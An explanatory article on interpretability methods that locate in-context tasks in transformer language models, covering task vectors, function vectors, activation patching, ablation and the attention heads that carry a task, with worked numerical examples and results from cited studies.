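# Task vectors and sparse attention: locating the parts of a language model that carry a task

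## What is being located, and in which parts of a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a capable model puts most of its probability on "dirty". The prompt contains no instruction to produce opposites, and the model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training) do not change while it processes the prompt, so the task has to come from the two worked examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. A few-shot prompt has worked examples before the query, and a zero-shot prompt is the query alone ("clean:"). *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow".

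If the two examples showed French translations instead and the query stayed the same, the right answer would be "propre". The weights are also the same in both runs, so some quantity inside the model must differ, and that difference must reach the place where the model produces its answer. Some researchers look for that quantity by extracting a task vector, a list of numbers that makes the model do the task when inserted into a run, and by finding the parts of the model that produce it. Others make the model's attention sparse by setting most of its internal links to exactly zero, so that a person can trace the rest.

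### One prompt on its way through a transformer

The model studied is nearly always a decoder-only transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word and punctuation mark in the example counts as one token, the prompt has ten token positions, and the last is the colon after "clean". The model looks up a vector for each token, typically a few thousand numbers long. The final colon therefore starts with the same vector as the two earlier colons, apart from information about word order. This vector contains no information about cleanliness or opposites. By the last layer, the vector at that position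 has to lead the model to predict "dirty" over every other word in its vocabulary.

Everything that happens in between happens by addition. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each position as having a residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. The value of the stream at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), and Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last position as a plain sum:

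hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + output of head 1 + output of head 2 + … + output of the MLP

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into one score per vocabulary item, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Each head adds its own term to the hidden state, so a researcher can remove or replace that term without changing the others in that layer. Later layers then compute from the altered hidden state.

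Only attention heads move information between positions. An MLP works on one position at a time, so the MLP at the final colon cannot fetch the word "cold" from position three. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, summarise the usual division as heads routing and combining information, with MLPs transforming it and often supplying stored facts. For this reason, Todd and colleagues search only the heads for the parts that carry a task. That still leaves 448 candidates in GPT-J, a small open model in their study with 28 layers of 16 heads, and 5,120 in the largest Llama 2 model, which has 80 layers of 64 heads.

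### How a head chooses what to read

Each head has its own learned matrices, which it applies to the residual stream. One matrix produces a query vector at the position being updated. Two others produce a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The query and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what information it takes from them. To compute a score for each position, the head takes the dot product of the query with that position's key and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in the query. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the position being updated.

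In an invented example, one head, reading from the final colon, gives "cold" and "small" a score of 2 each and the other eight positions a score of 0. The softmax raises the constant e to each score, which gives 7.39 for each of the two words and 1 for each of the other positions, then divides each result by the total of 22.8. "Cold" and "small" get a weight of about 0.32 each. The other eight positions get about 0.04 each, or 0.35 together, which is more than either of the words the head seems to focus on. An ordinary softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every head keeps a link to every position it can attend to, which is the problem sparse attention addresses.

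A head's attention pattern is the full table of its weights, for every reading position and every earlier position. No position can read from a later one, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. In the example, the first colon comes before any answer, so it can hold no evidence that the task is opposites, while the final colon can draw on both pairs. Consistent with this, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that, of the vectors extracted at various tokens of a prompt, those that could carry a task over to a new prompt tended to come from the colons. Todd and colleagues also found that, at the last token, the heads with the strongest effect on the task put most of their weight on the examples' outputs, here "cold" and "small".

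The attention pattern shows only which positions a head reads from, so it is not enough to explain the head's effect. Two heads with identical patterns can write entirely different vectors because their value and output matrices differ, and later layers may not use what either one writes.

### Present, effective, explained

Here, "attribution" means the causal claim that a named component carries a task, so that changing the component's output changes whether the model does the task. The literature also uses the word in other ways, such as for scores of how much each input word mattered. Testing a model only from outside shows an auditor how it behaved on the prompts tried. Barez and colleagues note that such tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. A sound attribution would give the auditor a specific component to monitor or disable, and a prediction to check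 on new prompts.

Three questions run together easily here: where information about the task is present, which component changes the output, and how the computation works.

The presence of task information is the easiest to establish. A researcher collects hidden states from many antonym prompts and many translation prompts and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain something that separates the two sets, but that may only be a trace of the French words in one set of prompts. Even if the probe detects the task itself, its success doesn't show whether the model uses that information, and Barez and colleagues list causal claims among the inappropriate uses of probes.

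Testing whether a component affects a model's output requires changing the component. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between predicting an output and affecting it, using a model's refusals of harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, we can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing those activations makes the model refuse more or less often, we can claim that the replacement has that effect under the conditions tested. Neither result identifies *the* refusal mechanism or shows that the effect will hold under a new kind of jailbreak.

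Explaining how the computation works is a further step, which requires naming the components, the links between them and what passes along each link. Researchers call such a description a circuit when a small set of parts accounts for most of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues treat finding an influential component as only a starting point, since a part with a strong effect may still be a small piece of the mechanism. Hendel and colleagues show that a task vector changes what the model does, but state that they do not explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

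### Patching and ablation

The standard way to change a component is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, describes the procedure as using two prompts and three runs.

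For the antonym task, the clean prompt is "hot: cold, big: small, clean:". The corrupted prompt, "hot: small, big: cold, clean:", swaps the two answers, so it has the same ten tokens but its pairs are no longer opposites. The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the output of one head at the final colon. The second run, on the corrupted prompt without intervention, is the baseline. In the third run, also on the corrupted prompt, the researcher replaces that head's output with the saved value and lets all later layers compute as usual.

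Suppose the model gives "dirty" a probability of 0.80 on the clean prompt, 0.10 on the corrupted prompt, and 0.31 on the corrupted prompt with the patched head. The effect of the patch is 0.31 − 0.10 = 0.21. The gap between the two prompts is 0.70, so patching this head recovers 0.21 / 0.70, or 30 per cent, of it. The researcher then repeats the patched run for each of the other heads, and over many prompts.

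Ablation needs only the clean prompt. The researcher sets the head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures how much worse the model does. If the probability of "dirty" falls from 0.80 to 0.60 (invented numbers again), the model has lost a quarter of that probability. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. A head may write much the same vector whatever the text, and later layers may depend on it. Setting the head to zero removes that vector along with anything specific to the task.

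Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to ablation for most purposes. Ablating a head does damage if the head carried any useful information, such as the fact that the text is in English or that a single word should follow a colon. The clean and corrupted prompts in the example share those properties, so patching between them leaves that information in place and isolates whatever depends on the pairing of the words. However, patching cannot detect what the two prompts have in common. In Heimersheim and Nanda's illustration, a patch between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that distinguish the two people but miss any that represent the fact that the answer should be a country. A patching result is always relative to the pair of prompts used, which is easy to forget when the result is presented as a list of important heads.

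The unit of measurement matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They generally trust the difference between two logits, such as those of "dirty" and "small", more than a probability.

### Sufficient and necessary

The patch above, from the clean run into the corrupted one, tests whether the head's output is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. A patch in the other direction tests whether the head's normal output is *necessary* to keep the behaviour, as does ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small imaginary circuits to show why the two tests can pick out different heads.

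If the model needs both head A and head B to produce the answer, A is necessary but not sufficient. Breaking A alone in the clean run ruins the answer, but restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't bring it back, because B is still wrong. If either head is enough, A is sufficient but not necessary. Restoring A in the corrupted run then brings the answer back, while breaking A in the clean run changes nothing, because B still works.

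The second case occurs in practice. Researchers have found backup heads, which contribute little in normal runs and take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so ablation would show only the remaining 0.3. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a head does not matter.

Barez and colleagues use both a strict and a loose test of sufficiency. The strict test replaces everything outside the candidate set with values from a corrupted run, and the set has to reproduce the behaviour by itself. The loose test is the patch already described, which inserts the candidate's clean output and leaves the rest of the model free to respond. A single head in a middle layer could hardly pass the strict test, since other components still have to turn "give the opposite" into "dirty". When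 task vectors work, they are sufficient in the loose sense. Todd and colleagues describe theirs as triggering a procedure that the model then executes. This is a causal finding, but it does not identify the components that do most of the computation. Barez and colleagues report that even a whole circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time generally cannot reveal whether that component's effect would stay the same if another component changed, which limits how such results can be combined. When they tested this directly on one well-studied pair of heads, however, the effect changed by less than 3 per cent in the median run.

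### Two things called a task vector

The name "task vector" first referred to a different object. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on a task (that is, trained it further, which changes its weights) and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. The difference is a weight-space task vector. It has one entry for every weight, so billions in a large model, and adding it to the original weights changes the model for every prompt until someone subtracts it. This meaning is still current. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) uses it to analyse merged models, which researchers build by adding several such differences, each multiplied by a chosen factor, to one set of original weights.

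Hendel and colleagues borrowed the name for a vector of activations, explaining in a footnote that the two ideas share a motivation. Their vector is a hidden state with a few thousand entries. It comes from running the model on a handful of examples, with no further training, and it affects only the run in which a researcher inserts it. In the running example, it would be the hidden state at the final colon, at some middle layer, after the model has processed "hot: cold, big: small".

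## Extracting a task vector from a hidden state

Suppose a researcher copies the hidden state at the final colon of "hot: cold, big: small, clean:" into a run on "clean:" alone, and the model outputs "dirty". The copied state may have contained the antonym rule or the answer itself. Attention heads in earlier layers can use "clean", so the model may already have computed "dirty" by a middle layer. Hendel and colleagues designed their extraction procedure to rule out the possibility that the state contained the answer.

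They treat in-context learning as two stages. Write S for the worked examples and x for the query. A learning stage turns the examples into a vector θ, and an application stage computes the answer from θ and the query:

θ = A(S), answer = f(x; θ)

The architecture doesn't require a model to work in two stages. The final position can attend to both the examples and the query at every layer, so the model could compare the query with each example without ever forming a summary of the task. The procedure tests whether the two stages can be separated without losing much accuracy.

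### Two runs and a substitution

For the task of naming an object's colour, the steps are:

1. Write a prompt with the examples and a dummy query, which is not the query of interest: "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Run the model on this prompt and save the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. This state is θ.
3. Start a second run on the real query alone, "Corn →", and after layer L replace the hidden state at the arrow with θ.
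4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and check whether the model predicts "Yellow".

Because of the dummy query, θ may contain information about plums but none about corn, so it cannot supply the answer. Hendel and colleagues also tried keeping the real query and blocking attention to it, but this worked poorly. Layers after L could also read the examples directly without using θ, so the second run is separate and contains no examples.

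The substitution erases any information about "Corn" at the arrow position, so later heads must copy the word from its own position and later layers must combine it with θ. L has to lie somewhere in the middle because the arrow's vector contains nothing from the examples before the first layer, and after the last layer θ alone determines the output, so the model would give the same answer to every query.

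Hendel and colleagues chose L by trying different layers on a development set, a group of queries held out for this purpose, and taking the layer with the highest accuracy. Choosing among dozens of layers on the test queries would inflate the final score, since some layer would do well by luck. The three LLaMA models they tested have 32, 40 and 60 layers, yet accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all of them. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* repeats the search on Google's Gemma 3 models, with eight examples per prompt and 50 development queries per task, and also finds the best layers around the middle.

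### How much accuracy the vector keeps

Hendel and colleagues used 18 tasks with single-token answers: six algorithmic, four translation, four linguistic and four factual. They tested seven open models, LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J 6B, and Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. The models kept around 80 to 90 per cent of their ordinary in-context accuracy when θ replaced the examples, but reached only 10 to 20 per cent when given the query alone.

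The averages hide a good deal of variation between tasks, as these scores for LLaMA 13B show:

| Task | Query alone | Query with θ | Query with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| First item of a list | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

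For capitals, θ replaces the examples almost completely. For French, it recovers a little over half of what the examples add. The list task is a weak test of task vectors because the model usually names the first item anyway.

If θ represents the task, it should not depend much on the examples and dummy query that produced it. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, varying both. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks, and the vectors for each task formed their own cluster.

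### Injecting a vector that contradicts the examples

In ordinary use the examples stay in the prompt, where the later layers can attend to them. To test whether the model relies on them, Hendel and colleagues kept the examples of one task in the prompt and injected the vector of another. With next-letter examples in the prompt and a vector from the upper-case task, for instance, the model would answer the query "c" with "d" if it relied on the examples and "C" if it relied on the vector.

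| Task in the examples | Accuracy on it, without injection | Task of the injected vector | Accuracy on it, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 0.92 | To upper case | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | 0.95 | First item of a list | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | 0.96 | Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.95 |

In all three pairs, the model mostly performed the injected task, even though the examples in the prompt showed a different one. Hendel and colleagues conclude that from that point on, the model relies mainly on θ and largely disregards the examples.

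The two accuracy columns measure different tasks, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.77 is not a loss of accuracy on one task. The scores also don't show how many of the remaining 23 per cent of answers followed the examples and how many were wrong. The list pair is weak evidence, since the LLaMA models name the first item in 77 to 96 per cent of cases even without examples. The tense pair is much stronger evidence, because all seven models scored 0.00 on the "-ing" form without examples.

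### What the result attributes, and to what

The experiments locate the task at one token position after one layer, but they do not show how the remaining layers use θ and "Corn" to produce "Yellow".

The attribution is also coarse. θ is the entire hidden state, including any information about plums, arrows and word order, and the procedure does not isolate the part that carries the task. The procedure also does not identify the heads that wrote the task into the state, which is the purpose of function vectors.

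Some tasks do not seem to fit into one vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an injected vector acts like a single worked example blended from the original ones. They derive this for simplified transformers whose attention has no softmax. In these models, the input-to-output map estimated from a single example is a rank-one matrix, which turns every input into a multiple of one fixed vector. If such a matrix maps x to y and y back to x, then x and y are multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Mapping x to y and back multiplies x by c², which must equal 1, so y can only be x or −x.

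The conjecture therefore predicts that task vectors will fail on most tasks that run in both directions. Dong and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "a → A, B → b, c → C", where the model has to switch the case of each letter. Llama 7B scored 1.00 with ten examples but 0.55 with the vector, which is close to guessing. Vectors scored 0.91 and 0.99 on the two directions separately. The vector did better on antonyms, which also run in both directions (0.73, compared with 0.83 with examples), and Dong and colleagues liken antonyms to the y = −x case. The proof covers only the simplified models, but the result in a real model is decent support for the conjecture because the prediction was so specific.

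Counting is another exception. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, vectors for counting the colours or fruits in a three-item list recovered less than half the accuracy that 32 examples gave. When a prompt asked for several different subtasks in a row, the vector at the final colon supported only the first.

### Averages and differences

A vector taken from one prompt reflects that prompt's examples and dummy query as well as the task. Averaging over many prompts cancels much of the effect of the particular examples and query. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) averages over sequences and over 15 to 30 late positions in each, when the context has largely made the task clear. However, an average keeps everything the prompts have in common, including their format.

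Subtraction removes more of it. The researcher runs each query twice, with and without examples, and averages the change in the hidden state at the last token:

v = average over queries of (state with examples − state without examples)

The subtraction cancels whatever the query contributes equally to both runs. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (Horiba, Cho and Yakoh, 2026) computes this mean difference over 256 queries, with four examples per label. The same subtraction works when the prompt contains a written instruction instead of examples. Because v is a change and not a complete state, the researcher adds it to the hidden state of the new run, which preserves the information about the query already at that position.

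The extraction method can change what a researcher finds. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) compares a mean difference with Hendel's vector on a task of tracking a walk through a graph, and finds that the two vectors are nearly at right angles. The comparison does not isolate the effect of subtraction, though, because the mean difference comes from the tokens that name the nodes, while Hendel's vector comes from the line break before the answer.

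A mean difference is also the same for every query, and how much this matters depends on the layer. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) added one after the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Average accuracy on eight classification benchmarks fell from 63.5 per cent with no vector to 55.7 per cent. After the last layer, the model only multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W to get the logits. Since W(h + v) = Wh + Wv, adding the vector v shifts a given label's logit by the same amount for every query. This can offset a general bias towards one label, but it cannot change how the model processes a particular query, as a vector added at a middle layer can.

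### Vectors learned by gradient descent

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, do without extraction. They add a vector θ to the hidden state of a zero-shot prompt, measure the probability of the right answer, and adjust the entries of θ by gradient descent to minimise

−log p(right answer | query, θ)

The model's weights stay fixed. The method uses no few-shot prompt, so the quality of the model's own task representation does not limit the result.

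They compared methods on seven datasets, three of simple word tasks and four of sentence classification. At the last token of layer 16 in Llama 3.1 8B, the learned vectors averaged 83.5 per cent accuracy, Hendel's method 37.8 per cent and function vectors 37.3 per cent. With eight worked examples, the model reached slightly under 80 per cent. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the extracted vectors because it fixes the layer in advance instead of choosing the best one for each task, but the learned vectors were ahead at every layer.

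Learned vectors also work where extracted ones fail. At the fourth token of the prompt, they scored 78.4 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for Hendel's method. They still had a clear effect in late layers, where extracted vectors do badly. Earlier work had suggested that a model can no longer use a task vector beyond a certain depth. Yang and colleagues' result counts against this, so a failed injection at some layer is poor evidence that the layer cannot use task information.

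Yang and colleagues also traced how the vectors take effect. They multiplied θ by each later head's value and output matrices, summed the products and injected the sum in place of θ. This recovered much of the gain. Accuracy fell far more when they zeroed the 10% of later heads with the highest estimated influence on the answer than when they zeroed a random 10%.

Five training runs on the same task gave similar vectors, and different tasks mostly gave different ones. The exception was two datasets that share the labels "true" and "false", which gave moderately similar vectors. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer words largely determine a learned vector's direction. If so, the vector may partly encode which words to output rather than the rule for choosing between them.

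### Matching the model's in-context predictions

Accuracy records only whether the top answer is right. Kwon and colleagues argue that a task vector should do what the examples do, and so should reproduce the whole distribution of predictions that the examples produce. They measure the gap with

d = average over queries of KL(P with examples ‖ P with vector)

where each P is the model's distribution over the task's labels. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

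As an invented example, suppose that a model, when given examples, labels a film review "positive" with probability 0.80 and "negative" with probability 0.20. A vector that leads to probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 has a divergence of 0.03, and one that leads to 0.99 and 0.01 has a divergence of 0.43. Both vectors give the right answer, and the loss that Yang and colleagues minimise is lower for the second. By Kwon and colleagues' criterion, the second is much worse, because it makes the model far more confident than the examples do.

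Computing d requires no labelled test data. Across four extraction methods, four benchmarks and two models, lower d correlated with higher accuracy, and most correlations exceeded 0.6 in magnitude. This is partly expected because the models' in-context predictions are usually right on such benchmarks, so a vector that reproduces them will usually be right too.

Kwon and colleagues then designed a method to make d small. They run 256 unlabelled queries with and without examples, and fit a matrix that predicts the change in the final hidden state from the zero-shot state. For a new query, the matrix supplies the vector to add. On Llama 3.1 8B this gave 75.5 per cent over eight benchmarks, against 70.8 for Hendel's vector and 82.7 with the examples themselves. (The method is called Linear Task Vector, or LTV, the abbreviation Yang and colleagues use for their learned vectors.)

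This method compresses examples well but does little to locate a task. The vector differs for every query, and for a hidden state of 4,096 entries, the matrix that produces it has almost 17 million entries. The vector also acts after the last layer, when the model has finished computing, so it reproduces the outcome of in-context learning without showing where the model carried the task.

### Better results, weaker evidence

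The model itself produces Hendel's θ while processing examples, whereas a learned vector comes from a search for any vector that leads to the right answer. If a learned vector works, that shows the later layers can do the task when given a suitable input, but not that the model ever produces such an input on its own.

Work on a related method shows that a training objective can inflate an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, study distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the hidden state and patches only the part of the state along it. They compare this with patching the whole state, which involves no learning. In a sentiment task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state.

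They explain that, to a first approximation, the effects of a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. If one part moves the answer by 3 and the whole moves it by 1, the rest must move it back by 2. The training loss falls as the probability of the target answer rises, so training tends to find directions that leave out this opposing part. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained for the effect of the whole state instead of the largest possible effect, most of the excess disappeared. They did not test task vectors, but Yang and colleagues train theirs with the same kind of loss, and those vectors are less constrained than a patch, which takes its content from a real run.

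A learned vector may also work through a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen with patched directions. A direction can mix a component that varies between prompts but has no effect on the output with one that could affect the output but stays constant in normal runs. Patching along this direction uses the variation in the first component to activate the second, and the result can be mistaken for evidence of how the model normally works.

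This worry partly applies to extracted vectors too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions, including patching along a mean difference, move hidden states outside their natural range. They consider this harmless where later layers ignore the deviation, and harmful where it activates hidden pathways, which can happen even when the output is exactly what the researcher expected. Horiba and colleagues scale the vector they add to the length of the hidden state, so a large deviation is quite possible with their method.

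High accuracy does not identify a unique direction either. Horiba and colleagues split mean-difference vectors into parts and searched for the weighting that gave the best accuracy. Splitting along directions derived from the task's labels gave the most reliable gains, but splitting along random directions often raised accuracy too.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting a learned effect next to the effect of copying the model's own state at the same place. Figures from Yang and colleagues allow roughly this comparison. Yang and colleagues write Hendel's vector as a difference from the current query's state, so adding it amounts to replacing that state with the one from the few-shot run. At layer 16, this scored 37.8 per cent, and the learned vectors scored 46 points higher. The extra points show what the later layers can be made to do, but they are not evidence of what the examples had put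 in that state.

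## Finding the attention heads that carry a task

Hendel and colleagues copy a whole hidden state, regardless of which attention heads contributed to it. Todd and colleagues instead score each head by how much its output helps the model do a task, then add up the average outputs of the few highest-scoring heads to get a function vector.

### Scoring each head by patching

The procedure is a form of activation patching that inserts an average output, not one saved from a single run:

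1. Run the model on 100 clean prompts per task, each with ten worked examples and a query that the model answers correctly. Average each head's output at the last token.
2. Make 25 corrupted prompts per task by shuffling the examples' answers, so that they no longer match their inputs.
3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt and record the probability of the right answer to the query.
4. Run the same prompt again with one head's output replaced by that head's average from step 1, and record how much the probability rises.
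5. Repeat step 4 for every head. Average each head's rises over the prompts of a task, and then over tasks.
6. Rank the heads by this score and keep the top ones.
7. For each task, add up the kept heads' averages from step 1.

The score in step 5 is the average indirect effect, or AIE. If a(h, p) is the output of head h at the last token of prompt p, the four quantities are:

ā(h, t) = average of a(h, p) over the clean prompts of task t

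effect(h, p) = P(right answer | corrupted prompt p, with head h's output set to ā(h, t)) − P(right answer | p)

AIE(h) = average over tasks of the average effect(h, p) on each task's corrupted prompts

v(t) = sum of ā(h, t) over the kept heads

The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect among the paths through which it acts. Here the cause is the set of worked examples, and the indirect effect is the part that reaches the answer through one head.

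Like Hendel's dummy query, the averaging in step 1 removes most of the information about any one answer, because the 100 prompts have different queries.

The AIE tests each head separately for sufficiency in the loose sense, so a head that helps only in combination with another gets a low score. It also takes a lot of compute. Todd and colleagues used 18 tasks for GPT-J, which has 448 heads, and this comes to 448 × 25 × 18, or about 200,000, patched runs.

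### A worked case with three heads

Suppose a model has only three heads, A, B and C, and a researcher scores them on two tasks with two corrupted prompts each. All the numbers here are invented. The table gives the probability of the right answer:

| Corrupted prompt | No patch | A patched | B patched | C patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, first | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Antonyms, second | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
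| Capitals, first | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Capitals, second | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Patching A raises the probability by 0.12 and 0.08 on the antonym prompts, an average of 0.10, and by 0.08 and 0.04 on the capital prompts, an average of 0.06. A's AIE is the mean of the two averages, 0.08. The same calculation gives 0.01 for B and 0.03 for C, so a researcher who keeps the two heads with the highest AIEs would choose A and C.

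Suppose each head's output has just two entries. If A's average output on clean antonym prompts is (2, 0) and C's is (1, 1), the antonym vector is their sum, (3, 1). If their average outputs on clean capital prompts are (0, 3) and (0, −1), the capital vector is (0, 2). The same two heads therefore give a different vector for each task.

The capital vector includes head C because of its effect on antonyms, even though patching C makes the right capital less likely. If the researcher had ranked heads on capitals alone, they would have chosen A and B.

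### Where the heads are

Todd and colleagues kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of Llama 2 70B's 5,120, about 2 per cent in each model. No single head has a large effect. The highest AIE in GPT-J is about 0.053, which means that patching the best head raises the probability of the right answer by about 5 percentage points. In Llama 2, the highest AIE falls with model size, from about 0.047 at 7 billion parameters to 0.037 at 70 billion.

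The top heads cluster in the middle layers of most of the models, and somewhat earlier in GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) gives the positions of the top ten heads in GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0. Nine are in layers 8 to 15 and one is in layer 24.

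These heads attend to the examples' answers, which resembles the behaviour of induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. However, only three of the ten heads score high on a standard test for induction. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares the two kinds of head by applying the same AIE procedure to 37 tasks.

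The ranking is fairly stable from task to task, at least in GPT-J. When Adler and colleagues recomputed it on single tasks, they recovered seven of Todd's ten heads for antonyms, eight for capitals and seven for the past tense.

### Injecting the sum

A high AIE shows that a head helps when the prompt contains scrambled examples. Replacing the examples with the heads' summed outputs, v(t), is a harder test. Todd and colleagues add v(t) to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, and count how often the model's top prediction is right. The table averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tense and plurals.

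| Model | What the researchers add | Zero-shot prompt | Shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Nothing | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-J | Average hidden state of a layer | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | Nothing | 6.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | Function vector | 57.1% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | Nothing | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 83.8% | 96.5% |

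These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so 57.5 per cent is the share of GPT-J's correct answers that the vector preserves, not the accuracy on all queries. Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J test without this filter and found similar results, with slightly lower accuracy on a few tasks.

The six tasks also resemble those used to choose which heads to keep. A further 34 tasks partly address this problem, because many of them require the model to pick an item out of the prompt, and no task of that kind was used to compute the AIE. On these, the function vector reached 46.1 per cent in GPT-J and 74.2 per cent in Llama 2 70B with zero-shot prompts.

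The results vary widely between tasks, which the average does not show. In a separate GPT-J experiment on the same six tasks, the vector scored 83.2 per cent on capitals and 19.7 per cent on the past tense. It had little effect on some of the other tasks, including synonyms and sentiment.

The comparison with the layer average shows that selecting heads helps, but 9.5 per cent is a poor measure of how well a whole hidden state can carry a task, because Todd and colleagues add the average state to the one already at the colon. Hendel and colleagues instead replace that state and search for the best layer, and they kept most of the in-context accuracy in tests on models that included GPT-J. The function vector work clearly adds a short list of heads that account for the vector's contents.

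### Gradients instead of patches

Patching needs a separate run for every head. A gradient gives an estimate for all heads at once. One backward pass through the model computes, for each entry of each head's output, how fast the right answer's probability rises as that entry increases. The estimated effect of a patch is then

effect(h, p) ≈ gradient · (ā(h, t) − a(h, p))

For example, if the gradient were (0.02, −0.01) and the patch would change the head's output by (3, 1), the estimated rise would be 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranks heads this way on 200 prompts that ask the model to continue an abstract pattern of words. The estimate assumes that probability changes linearly with the head's output, so it is less reliable for larger changes.

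*Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) uses a different backward calculation, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It works back from the last layer, dividing the score of the right answer among the components that produced it, and has special rules for the nonlinear steps that make ordinary gradients noisy. The prompts contain written instructions instead of examples. In "Predict the country of the capital city", for instance, the word "country" defines the task. A head scores high if much of the answer traces back through its attention to that word.

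On three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this method was about 500 times faster than patching. It chose mostly different heads, which gave better function vectors, with accuracy up to 0.194 higher. That advantage in accuracy applies when one set of heads has to serve every task. When Pham and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, patching did about as well. The comparison also isn't quite even, because this method needs a person to mark the words that define the task and patching doesn't.

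Pham and colleagues also changed where the heads' outputs are injected. Todd's function vector puts the outputs of heads from many layers into a single layer. Pham and colleagues instead inserted each head's average output at that head's own position, which raised accuracy by up to 0.156, however they had chosen the heads. Todd and colleagues had tried much the same thing on GPT-J and found little difference on average. The newer result suggests that a function vector may be weak because of where it was injected, rather than because the heads were poorly chosen.

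### Comparing a head with its usual output

A head may write a large vector at every colon, whatever the text is about. Adler and colleagues therefore look for heads that behave unusually on the task. They use a mean field, an estimate of what a head writes on average at a given token in ordinary text, and subtract it:

r(h, t) = ā(h, t) − mean-field output of head h at a colon

One method ranks heads by the length of r, which measures how much a head's output departs from normal. It takes one run per prompt and needs no corrupted prompts, but it doesn't measure whether the departure affects the answer.

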